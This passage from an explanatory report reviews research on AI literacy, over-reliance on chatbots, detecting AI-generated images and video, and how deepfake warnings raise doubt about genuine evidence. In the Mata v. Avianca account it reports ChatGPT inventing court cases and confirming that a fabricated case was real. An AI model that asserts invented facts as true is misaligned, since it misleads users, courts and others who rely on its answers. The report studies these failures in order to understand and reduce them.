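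But real knowledge might also mislead people. If those who understand AI better think it is more capable, as Tully's high scorers did, they might expect too much of its answers. To settle this, researchers would need to give the same people a test and a self-rating, let them work with a chatbot, and see which of the two predicts their overestimates, which neither team did.

### Literate programmers and bad code

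Whether AI-literate people accept fewer wrong answers is a separate question from whether they want to use AI. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) had programmers work on tasks with advice from a generative model. Some of the advice was bad because the model had not seen the data file and filled in likely column names that didn't exist. This is one of the few experiments in which the error was a fabrication rather than a slip in reasoning.

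In an experiment with 542 American programmers, those with higher AI literacy took less advice. The difference was largest for bad advice, but they also took somewhat less good advice, so their mistrust made them miss some useful help. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a summary of the experiment by the company OwnYourAI, reports that bad advice reduced advice-taking by 5.6% on the task where it appeared and by 9.4% on the next one. If the company has the numbers right, the larger drop came after the task with the error, which suggests that people can react to errors clumsily.

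The study plan for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* offers a reason why earlier experiments found that AI literacy makes people rely on AI more. In one of them, reading about AI raised the share of decisions people handed over to it by 14.1 percentage points. But the AI was mostly right, so relying on it more was the correct response. AI-literate people who are only responding to the quality of the advice will look trusting in an experiment where most of it is good and sceptical in one where a lot of it is bad.

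Motives matter as well as knowledge. In a survey of 382 undergraduates, *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) found that how much students relied on AI was associated with how useful and easy to use they believed it was. Their AI literacy was associated with how they relied on it, such as whether they used it to test their own draft or to supply the ideas. If this holds more widely, a lesson could improve how people use a chatbot without reducing how much they use it.

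### Lawyers who filed cases that never existed

Lawyers have good reason to check an answer, because their names are on the filing, and they have the training and databases to do it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case, a passenger was suing the airline over an injury from a serving cart. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for about thirty years, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and a colleague signed the filing in March 2023. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find several of the cases, and the judge ordered the firm to produce them. The firm then filed text that ChatGPT had generated as if it were the courts' opinions. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

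Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for "like, a super search engine". When he couldn't find a case elsewhere, he thought that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. It never occurred to him that it could be made up. He held the lookup theory and, as Posner and colleagues would predict, protected it by explaining away the evidence against it. So the most famous example of misplaced trust in a chatbot involved someone who didn't know the risk, and a short explanation of sampling would have addressed his mistake.

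Lawyers who did the same thing later are less able to claim they didn't know the risk. In February 2025, about twenty months after the *Mata* ruling and its worldwide publicity, a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers in a suit against Walmart over a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases didn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025 and was then growing by several a day, so the total a year later is presumably much higher.

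Many of the database's entries concern people who represented themselves, and it covers only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. Courts receive millions of filings, and nobody knows how many contain text from a chatbot, so the count can't be used to estimate what share of lawyers fail to check. The entries do show that publicity did not stop the practice.

Machine learning researchers are even stronger evidence that understanding the mechanism isn't enough. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, reported about a hundred invented references in roughly fifty of the more than 4,800 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Many of the people who publish there could write out the sampling formula from memory. But these were about 1% of the papers scanned, and the co-author who compiled the references may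 not have been the one who knew most about language models.

### Why doubt doesn't turn into checking

The most common explanation is fluency. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how difficulty normally prompts people to monitor their thinking, and how instant, well-written answers remove that prompt. Fernandes and colleagues' data fit this. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average confidence was 82 for answers that turned out to be right and 77 for answers that turned out to be wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, confidence would identify the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the figure for the group without AI was almost the same (61%), so people are poor at spotting their own errors on these problems even without fluent text.

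Laziness is another possible explanation, and if it were the main cause, paying people should help. Participants in the second Aalto experiment could earn a bonus for judging their scores accurately, but they overestimated as much as before, though the bonus was only 50 pence. Valerio Capraro and colleagues also tested payment, in an experiment reported by the trade site nocode.tech in *AI advice made people 3x less accurate and 2x more confident*. They asked obscure questions about films and offered advice from a model they had picked because it usually got them wrong. With advice available, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for right answers barely changed this. People will put in effort for money when they think effort is needed, but here they apparently thought they already had the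 answer.

Time pressure surely plays a part in offices and law firms, but it has the least direct evidence of the explanations. More time might not help much, since the Estonian pupils who took longer over their puzzles rejected more right advice as well as more wrong advice. General calls for scepticism may not help either. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments in which people sorted images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Such calls didn't improve their results and tended to make them worse.

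Dependence that builds up over weeks would explain why people who once checked answers have stopped. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports on 67 people who judged news headlines and images over four weeks. With a chatbot's help, they were 21% more accurate at spotting fakes. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than at the start, although about a quarter of them felt they were improving. The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as having gradually moved from judging for themselves to accepting the chatbot's view. With about 50 news items in all, harder headlines or boredom towards the end could account for some of the fall. If the effect is real, people will take longer to check and catch less as they lose the skill.

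### When a check is worth making

There is a less flattering explanation for the people who worry about all this, which is that many users are right not to check. A check is worth making when

error rate × cost of a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer takes an hour to fix and a check takes three minutes. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, each three-minute check saves 12 minutes of fixing on average. If the chatbot improves and is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check saves 1.2 minutes, less than it takes, so a sensible person stops checking. Dividing the time a check takes by the time a wrong answer takes to fix gives the error rate above which checking saves time. The times below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

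| Answer | Minutes to check | Minutes lost if wrong | Check if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of an actor, to settle a chat | 2 | 1 | Never worth it |
| A figure in an internal report | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| A case cited in a court filing | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that failing to monitor one's work with a chatbot may be a reasonable adaptation. Their results lend this some support, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 on the logic problems and people alone averaged under 10. Pasting in the question and copying the answer was therefore a good policy for most participants.

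Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the error rate, which people underestimate. Before the task, participants thought that ChatGPT alone would solve about 16 or 17 of the 20 problems. Afterwards they thought it would solve nearly 18, which implies an error rate of about one in ten. The actual rate was about one in three. Working through the problems with the chatbot had made their estimate worse, probably because nobody told them which answers were wrong. A person with that belief could do the arithmetic correctly and still skip every check that is worthwhile at an error rate of 30% but not at 10%.

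Errors cluster in obscure details, so a lawyer used to a 2% overall error rate will also underestimate the errors in case references by applying that rate to them. Knowing that models sample ought to help prevent this mistake.

Rare errors are harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people who searched images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Suppose that someone who checks a chatbot's answers catches 90% of the errors when one answer in five is wrong, and 70% when one in fifty is. Out of 1,000 answers from the worse chatbot, 200 are wrong and 20 of those go unnoticed. Out of 1,000 from the better one, 20 are wrong, and 6 go unnoticed if the person keeps checking, or all 20 if they stop. Someone who stops checking when the chatbot improves tenfold therefore ends up with as many unnoticed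 errors as before, and gains only the time they used to spend checking.

Checking less may be a good choice for internal reports. It is odd to call it over-reliance because some wrong answers get through, when the same number got through under constant checking. Wolfe's result is a better argument for checks that don't depend on alertness, such as typing a case number into a legal database, which works as well for the fiftieth reference as for the first. It doesn't justify a habit of rereading, because a check that misses more errors is worth less.

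References in court filings are still worth checking even when the chatbot is very good. If 2% of references are fake, a brief with ten references has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. A lawyer might still decide not to check if judges rarely notice. Suppose a lawyer loses 1,000 minutes when the court spots a fake case, but the court spots only one in ten. Each fake then loses the lawyer 100 minutes on average, so a two-minute check of each reference only breaks even at a 2% error rate. This calculation leaves out the time opposing lawyers spend looking for a case that doesn't exist, the time the judge spends ordering the firm to produce it, and the harm to the client whose argument has lost its support. Because most of the harm falls on other people, courts have a reason to fine lawyers even when skipping the check made sense for the lawyer.

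## Does knowing how fake images are made help people spot them and stop sharing them?

Someone who scrolls past a striking photograph usually has only the photograph to go on, without anything like the legal database where a lawyer can look up a case number. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the railway lines, stopped trains until it had made safety inspections, and 32 services ran late.

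Researchers have mostly tried to teach people to recognise fake images by eye. A lesson can list the faults common in generated images, or explain how software makes the images and leave people to work out what to look for.

### Five short lessons

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested both approaches in one experiment. They recruited 1,200 American adults online and analysed the answers of 1,112, after removing people who had failed attention checks, finished unusually fast or slowly, or given the same answer for every image. One group had no lesson. The others each had one of five short lessons:

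- written tips on five common faults, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible shadows
- the same tips, each beside an example image
- a game that showed the same tips and images and gave players 30 seconds to click on each fault
- practice on ten images, with feedback on each answer but no tips
- a paragraph explaining how AI image generators work

Everyone then judged 15 images, five real photographs and ten fakes, and said whether they would share each one on social media. Half of the fakes had already gone viral. Two weeks later, participants judged 15 new images without another lesson.

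| Lesson | Fakes identified | Real photographs identified | Fakes identified two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Immediately after the lesson, only the groups given written or illustrated tips identified significantly more fakes than the group given no lesson. The game contained the same tips, but its 4.4-point gain could be chance, and the explanation group's 3.2-point gain could easily be chance. The written tips helped less with viral fakes (about 5 points), which people are most likely to see, than with other fakes (about 11).

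The explanation described how AI learns patterns from millions of example pictures and produces new ones from a short text. It included the sentence "AI can generate things that have never been seen before", which should weaken the belief that generators paste old pictures together. But it never mentioned sampling, so readers didn't learn that the software typically starts from random noise, or that it produces a likely-looking picture without first working out how the scene fits together. It also left out the errors this causes and where in a picture to look for them. The experiment therefore shows that one vague paragraph about AI didn't help much, not that understanding sampling doesn't help. Nobody checked whether the paragraph had changed anyone's idea of how a generator works.

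The tips included a more useful explanation than the explanation lesson, which never connected a fault to its cause. One tip explained that generators don't grasp how real objects are built or fit together, then listed the resulting faults, such as dysfunctional objects and illegible text.

People may also learn more from seeing how a fake image is made than from reading about it. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment by E. Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) in which one form of training showed real faces turning step by step into synthetic ones. According to Kamali and colleagues, that training and another on visible faults raised detection of synthetic faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points. Showing the process also shows learners the faults as they appear, so it doesn't isolate the effect of understanding how the images are made.

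### What was left after two weeks

At the follow-up, the group that had seen tips with example images still identified more fakes than the group without a lesson (68.4% against 63.5%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Geissler and colleagues had usable follow-up answers from only 764 people, about 127 per group. People who dropped out were younger than those who returned (38.5 years on average against 43.1), but they had identified almost as many fakes in the first session (65.3% against 66.7%), so losing them probably made the results less precise without favouring one group.

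If scores varied as much as in the first session, groups of 127 were large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 9 points, but the observed difference was 4.9. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 10. The advantage had clearly shrunk since the first session, but with the loss of precision, the data can't show whether it had disappeared.

The first study was exploratory, so Geissler and colleagues ran a second one with the same lessons and images, and registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. They recruited 600 Americans and analysed data from 561. The group without a lesson identified 68.5% of the fakes, compared with 79.8% after written tips, 81.1% after tips with images and 77.7% after the game. All three gains were significant. Practice with feedback (69.2%) and the explanation (71.8%) again made no significant difference. Two weeks later,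 the group that had seen tips with images identified 77.5% of the fakes and the group without a lesson 68.9%, a significant difference this time. Across the two studies, roughly half of the benefit of tips with images lasted two weeks.

The explanation group was about 3 points ahead in both studies, so the paragraph may have had an effect too small for either study to detect. But in the second study this group correctly identified fewer of the real photographs (80.2% against 83.3%), so they may just have called more images fake.

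### Skill and suspicion

Someone who calls every image fake will identify all the fakes, so identifying more fakes is not by itself evidence of greater skill. Signal detection theory measures how well people distinguish fakes from real photographs separately from how readily they call an image fake.

Signal detection theory assumes that each image gives the viewer an impression of how fake it looks. Fakes look more fake than real photographs on average, but the impressions overlap. The viewer calls an image fake when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of a fake and that of a real photograph, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the viewer can't tell them apart. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the viewer leans towards calling images real,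 and a negative c towards calling them fake.

Both can be calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of fakes that people call fake, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of real photographs that they call fake.

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the first study, the group without a lesson had a hit rate of 61.3% and a false alarm rate of 16.0%. The Z values are 0.29 and −0.99, which give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.35. The group that saw tips with images had rates of 74.3% and 20.0%. The Z values are 0.65 and −0.84, which give a d′ of 1.49 and a c of 0.09. The illustrated tips made people better at telling fakes from photographs, and also more willing to call an image fake.

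Of the 13-point gain in fakes identified with the illustrated tips, about 8 points came from skill and the other 5 from a greater readiness to say "fake", which also led people to reject four more real photographs in every hundred. If the tips had improved only skill, raising d′ to 1.49 while the false alarm rate stayed at 16%, people would have identified about 69% of the fakes.

The split is approximate because these calculations use group averages and each person saw only five real photographs. The extra false alarms in the first study could also be chance. Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive. The plausible effect of the illustrated tips ranged from a gain of about 1 point on real photographs to a loss of about 9. The second study is more reassuring, since people who saw illustrated tips identified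 83.1% of the real photographs, compared with 83.3% for people without a lesson.

The game shows why both measures are necessary. In the second study, it raised the share of fakes identified by 9 percentage points but lowered the share of real photographs identified by 8.5. Players had a d′ of 1.43, compared with 1.45 for people who had no lesson, so the game made them more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from photographs. It would have looked like a success if Geissler and colleagues had shown players only fakes.

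As with wrong advice from a chatbot, the harm from suspicion depends on how common fakes are. Two thirds of the test images were fake, presumably a far higher share than most people see in a day. If 50 of every 1,000 images were fake and the rates from the first study held, people without a lesson would catch about 31 fakes and wrongly reject 152 real photographs. People who had seen illustrated tips would catch about 37 and wrongly reject 190. If the tips did increase false alarms, people would wrongly reject about six more real photographs for each additional fake they caught.

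### Training people on faces

Another study also found that training helped people catch fakes but made them doubt more real images, though the balance between the two effects was different. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 32 portraits. Halfway through, one group learned to examine a face region by region for typical faults, while the other had a coffee break. Afterwards, the trained group correctly identified 79% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58% in the other group. But they correctly identified 63% of the real ones, compared with 78%. Overall accuracy was 71% for the trained group and 68% for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

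Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, a face generator released in 2021. Untrained ordinary viewers had a negative d′, meaning they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones. Researchers call this AI hyperrealism. One suggested reason is that generated faces are closer to the average face and so seem more familiar. After five minutes of examples and feedback, a separate sample of ordinary viewers identified 51% of the synthetic faces, compared with 31% for the untrained viewers. But their d′ was about zero, so the training had only brought them up to the level of guessing. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces, started at the level of guessing and improved well beyond it.

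Gray and colleagues also showed people a real and a synthetic face side by side and asked which was not real. This removed the effect of suspicion, because viewers couldn't call both faces fake. Ordinary viewers chose correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it. For super-recognisers, the figures were 54% and 64%.

### Intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues trained 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk on the faults of AI images and then judged 40 more. The talk used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The real ones had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake.

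Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 points in overall accuracy, mostly because the analysts became better at recognising real photographs. That would be unusual and welcome, but the published averages don't support it. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half judged B first and then A. The 9 points are how much more the B-first group improved than the A-first group. If set A was easier, the B-first group would improve more even if the talk had no effect.

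Comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same set avoids this problem. On one set, analysts identified 67% of the real photographs without training and 71% with it. On the other, they identified 61% and 63%. For AI-generated images, the figures were 78% and 87% on one set and 77% and 84% on the other. Training therefore improved accuracy by about 3 points on real photographs and 8 points on fakes, so analysts still caught more fakes without rejecting more real photographs. The separate signal detection analysis also avoids the problem, because it averages over both orders. In it, sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the change in threshold could be due to chance.

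| Training | Change in sensitivity (d′) | Change in threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Geissler, tips with images, first study | +0.21 | −0.26 |
| Geissler, tips with images, second study | +0.39 | −0.20 |
| Geissler, game, second study | −0.02 | −0.29 |
| Geissler, explanation, first study | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Geissler, explanation, second study | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| Rehman, faces | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| Gray, faces, ordinary viewers | +0.42 | −0.35 |
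| Gray, faces, super-recognisers | +0.71 | −0.34 |
| Kamali, photographs, analysts | +0.36 | −0.12 |

The figures for Geissler's and Rehman's studies come from group averages. A negative change in threshold means that people called more images fake, and every kind of training in the table lowered the threshold at least slightly. The analysts' training clearly improved their skill and made them only slightly more suspicious. It was also the longest in the table and deliberately included flawed real photographs, but the study was too small to show which feature mattered.

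The analysts' written comments show that they learned mostly to look for faults in the images. Before the talk they mentioned things like "hair" and "fingers", and afterwards one wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Only seven of the 115 comments after the talk included reasoning about how a generator might have produced the image, such as a guess at the prompt.

### Video

Geissler and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found people have more trouble spotting fake images than fake video or audio. But viewers also make many mistakes with recent AI video. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips and were right 60% of the time. They identified 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a text description, which is worse than guessing. They often mistook real footage of nature for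 AI.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 1,812 real clips and 16,038 generated clips from four open-source generators and five commercial providers. The reviewers had standard training in the task and its labels, and could consult a sheet of 16 still frames from each clip. They judged 60.3% of the generated clips correctly. Of the real clips, they judged 71.9% correctly, called 22.8% fake, and were uncertain about the rest. Neither study compared trained and untrained viewers, so neither measured how much a lesson would help with video.

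*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found that spotting AI faces and spotting AI voices are separate abilities, so training on pictures may do little to help people recognize a cloned voice on the phone.

### Recognising a fake and sharing it anyway

Even people who recognise a fake may pass it on. In Geissler and colleagues' first study, the group without a lesson would have shared 14.7% of the fakes they had identified. The tips with images, the game and the explanation each significantly lowered this percentage, but two weeks later none of the differences was significant. In the second study, no lesson significantly reduced sharing.

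| Lesson | First study | First study, two weeks later | Second study | Second study, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 11.1% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Tips with example images | 6.3% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| Game | 7.7% | 8.6% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Explanation of how generators work | 8.8% | 9.5% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

At the second study's follow-up, the explanation group was significantly more willing to share recognised fakes than the group without a lesson. This apparent increase in sharing, like the apparent reduction before it, probably came from differences between the comparison groups. The explanation group's own figure stayed between 8.8% and 11.7%, while the figure for people without a lesson fell from 14.7% to 2.7%. Most people share few images, so a few people who share many can change a group's average.

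The results for the written tips suggest the same. In the first study, the group given the tips would have shared 8.9% of the fakes it recognised, almost the same as the explanation group, but only the explanation group's result was statistically significant. That difference in significance is not enough to conclude that learning how images are made has its own effect on sharing.

Better detection can still reduce sharing, because people are more willing to share images they think are real. In the first study, out of every 100 fakes, the group without a lesson would have shared about nine that they had recognised and about ten that they had taken for real. The group that saw tips with images would have shared about five and six, respectively. By these rough estimates from group averages, about half of the sharing came from people who had been fooled, whom better detection could help, and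 the other half from people who knew or suspected that the image was fake.

Those people may not mean any harm. Someone might share an obviously fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket because it is funny, or share a fake to warn others about it. Geissler and colleagues asked only whether people would share each image, so we can't tell from their figures how many meant to deceive.

An accuracy prompt is another way to reduce sharing. It asks people to judge whether something is true, in the hope that they will keep thinking about accuracy afterwards. Rojas-Constain (2024), in *Accuracy nudges are not effective against non-harmful deepfakes*, tested one on 525 people in Colombia. Half of them first judged whether a neutral headline was true. Everyone then saw a false and a real headline about mpox, a real video of a dog with a baby, and a deepfake video of a dog carrying a baby as a human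 would. People who had seen the prompt were significantly less willing to share the false headline, but no less willing to share the deepfake.

It isn't clear why. The video may have been too convincing for a reminder about accuracy to help, or people may not have cared whether a cute video of a dog was real. Rojas-Constain points out that the two fakes differed in format and in how much harm they could do, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A fake video about mpox would have been a better comparison. Participants were also about twice as willing to share almost everything privately as publicly, and nobody outside a private chat can correct what people share in it.

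Confidence may also matter. In *Sure Enough to Share* (2026), 973 people each judged 18 silent videos, half of them AI-generated, and overconfidence in spotting AI videos was associated with intentions to share. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but it is a reason to measure confidence after any lesson, since people who wrongly believe they have learned to spot fakes may trust the ones they miss.

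### How long the cues last

Teaching people to look for visual faults works only while generators keep making those faults. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 100 faces from each of five generators for 18 kinds of fault. Faces from StyleGAN2, released in 2020, had 13 of them, including mismatched earrings and glasses that merged into the skin. Faces the researchers made through GPT-5 in 2025 had only five. Their eyes, teeth and ears no longer revealed that they were fake, but more than half looked too perfect, like advertising photographs.

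Newer fakes were often easier to spot. Guo and colleagues had 524 people each judge faces from one generator. Untrained people who saw one image at a time were right 57% to 58% of the time with StyleGAN2 and 75% to 82% with GPT-5. The newer images have a glossy look that is visible at a glance, while the small faults in older ones take careful inspection to find. Newer fakes may not stay easier to spot, since developers could make the default style plainer, and someone who wants to deceive people could try asking for a badly lit snapshot.

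The training results suggest that general lessons can quickly become outdated. People who had general training on faults from all five generators didn't improve on GPT-5 faces (75.1% accuracy before training and 75.7% after), and their accuracy on faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, another recent generator, fell from 88.0% to 81.2%. People who learned one generator's faults improved on GPT-5 faces from 82.0% to 93.9%. Everyone in the study had some training, so practice may account for part of the gains. But outside an experiment, people usually don't know which generator made a picture, or whether one did. They would need to learn the faults of each new generator and have some way to guess which ones to look for.

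Guo and colleagues found no significant decline in accuracy after five months, so people can remember what they learned about a particular generator. But that knowledge may be less useful if fakes are being made with different generators.

Other evidence suggests that fakes are becoming harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites work in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases its conclusion on tests that favoured the viewers, with faces shown at a reasonable size and no phones allowed. Results also depend on which images researchers choose. Gray and colleagues, whose viewers did badly, excluded faces with hats or glasses, and Guo and colleagues found that glasses were among the most common places for faults in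 StyleGAN images.

Geissler and colleagues give several reasons why such training could stay useful. They argue, for example, that people who spread disinformation often use cheap, fast tools because they don't need perfect pictures, and that the habit of inspecting an image doesn't depend on any one generator. The first reason is weaker if cheap tools also improve, and the second depends on people taking the time to inspect images. Geissler and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 2% of participants systematically examined images without being told to. In Gray and colleagues' experiment, trained ordinary viewers spent about 3.0 seconds on each face, compared with 1.6 seconds for untrained ones, and people scrolling through a feed may not spend that long.

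A visible fault, such as a hand with six fingers, is strong evidence that a picture is fake, but the absence of faults is only weak evidence that it is real, and becomes weaker as generators improve. Someone who has learned only a list of faults may assume that a picture without them is genuine. An explanation of how generators work could prevent that mistake, even though it didn't help people spot fakes in Geissler and colleagues' experiment. If software can produce a realistic picture of any scene someone describes, a realistic picture doesn't prove that the scene happened. Viewers have to look for evidence outside the picture, such as who took it and whether anyone else photographed the same event.

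Searching for such evidence has risks. Kamali and colleagues cite research by Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that people who searched online to check false stories could become more likely to believe them. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, can show where it first appeared, but Geissler and colleagues consider this too slow for everyday use. It would still be worth doing for a picture that could lead a railway to stop its trains.

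## Does warning people about fakes make them doubt genuine evidence?

The image lessons made people at least slightly more likely to call any picture fake. A warning alone could increase this suspicion more, because it puts people on guard without teaching them what to look for. Yet in the best-known theory of how to protect people from deception, the first step is a warning.

### Inoculation in theory

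In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can build resistance to persuasion much as a vaccinated body builds resistance to a virus. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) summarises the theory and applies it to lessons about AI. The treatment first makes people realise that they could be deceived. They then see a weakened example of the deceptive argument and work out, or read, why it is wrong.

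To teach students to resist invented references, a teacher could begin with the threat, a reference that the whole class accepts before learning that it doesn't exist. The weakened example is another fake with a visible flaw, such as a journal volume dated before the journal's first issue. The refutation is finding that flaw and explaining why a model would produce it. McGuire's followers also expect the treatment to protect people against arguments it didn't include, which they call umbrella protection. If they are right, a student who has practised on journal articles should also be warier of an invented court case. According to Komissarov, a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed this effect. McGuire also found that only giving people more reasons for what they already believe protects them less well than a refutation.

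Researchers at Cambridge, including Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, used the theory to develop prebunking, which prepares people for deception before they encounter it. In their game *Bad News*, players write misleading posts. In a field experiment on YouTube, 90-second videos about manipulation techniques reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view, and viewers got better at identifying those techniques.

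People use "warning" for messages with very different contents:

| Warning about | Example | What it helps people judge |
|---|---|---|
| A topic | "You may see a false story that this bridge has collapsed" | That story |
| A technique | "False stories often quote an expert who has no expertise in the subject" | Any story that uses the technique |
| What technology can do | "Software can now make a video of anyone saying anything" | Nothing in particular |

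A warning about the technology provides the threat in McGuire's inoculation theory, but usually not the weakened example or the refutation. People learn that fakes exist but get no better at telling which videos are fake.

In an invented example, a warning raises a viewer's estimate of the share of political clips that are fake from 5% to 20%. One clip looks slightly odd, in a way that is twice as common among fakes as among genuine clips. The viewer should put the chance that it is fake at about 10% before the warning and 33% after it. Another clip looks normal, in a way that is half as common among fakes as among genuine clips, and the chance that it is fake rises from about 3% to 11%. The viewer doubts both clips more but is no better at telling them apart. In signal-detection terms, the threshold for calling a clip fake has dropped and sensitivity hasn't changed. Some added doubt can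 be reasonable, since a viewer who had never heard of deepfakes should doubt video a little more after learning about them. The warning does harm when it pushes people's estimate well above the true share of fakes.

### Telling voters that deepfakes exist

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a warning about deepfakes in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. The warning appeared above a video and said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. It did not say that the video itself was fake.

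In the first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the actor's own recording and half saw a face-swapped version with the same content. In the second, 1,925 people watched a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Everyone then said whether they thought the video was a deepfake.

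| "This video is a deepfake" | Fake clip, no warning | Fake clip, warning | Genuine Romney clip, no warning | Genuine Romney clip, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The warning led about one more person in ten to call the fake clip a deepfake, and about as many more to call the genuine Romney clip one. On the seven-point scale, belief that the video was a deepfake rose by 0.5 for the face-swapped clip and by 0.73 for the genuine recording of the same speech. The difference between those increases could be due to chance, but if the warning had sharpened people's judgement, belief should have risen more for the fake clip than for the genuine one.

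The doubt also changed people's beliefs about Romney. The share who correctly answered whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion was 14.1 percentage points lower after the warning.

The test was unfavorable to the warning in some ways. The face-swapped clip had the same words and setting as the real one, and people could not tell them apart even without a warning, so they had little skill for a warning to draw on. The warning also came immediately before the video, whereas most people hear about deepfakes on the news days or months before they see a doubtful clip. Ternovski and colleagues describe their message as the alarmist kind common in the press, and caution that other ways of informing people may do less damage.

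A milder message also lowered belief in genuine evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of an official, John Carter, secretly filmed admitting to taking a bribe. Some first read a general reminder that deepfake videos exist, with a short explanation of the term. On a scale from −3 to 3, the reminder lowered belief in Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 when the video was genuine and from 2.14 to 0.73 when it was a deepfake. It didn't make people more likely to say that the video was fake.

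Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings altogether, to prevent cynicism. Their results are slightly more favorable to warnings than that advice suggests, because the reminder reduced belief in the fake confession twice as much as belief in the genuine one. With about 40 people per group, the difference between the two reductions could be chance (p is about .09 by a rough calculation from the published averages). A larger experiment could show whether the reminder helps people tell fake confessions from genuine ones.

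### Calling a genuine recording fake

General doubt helps guilty people dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Police can also mistake real evidence for a fake. In 2021 officers in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. According to Ternovski and colleagues, the arresting officer had judged the video with his "naked eye", and forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation.

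Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured how well the tactic works for politicians. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, more than 15,000 American adults learned about one of four real scandals involving offensive remarks. Some then read a false statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

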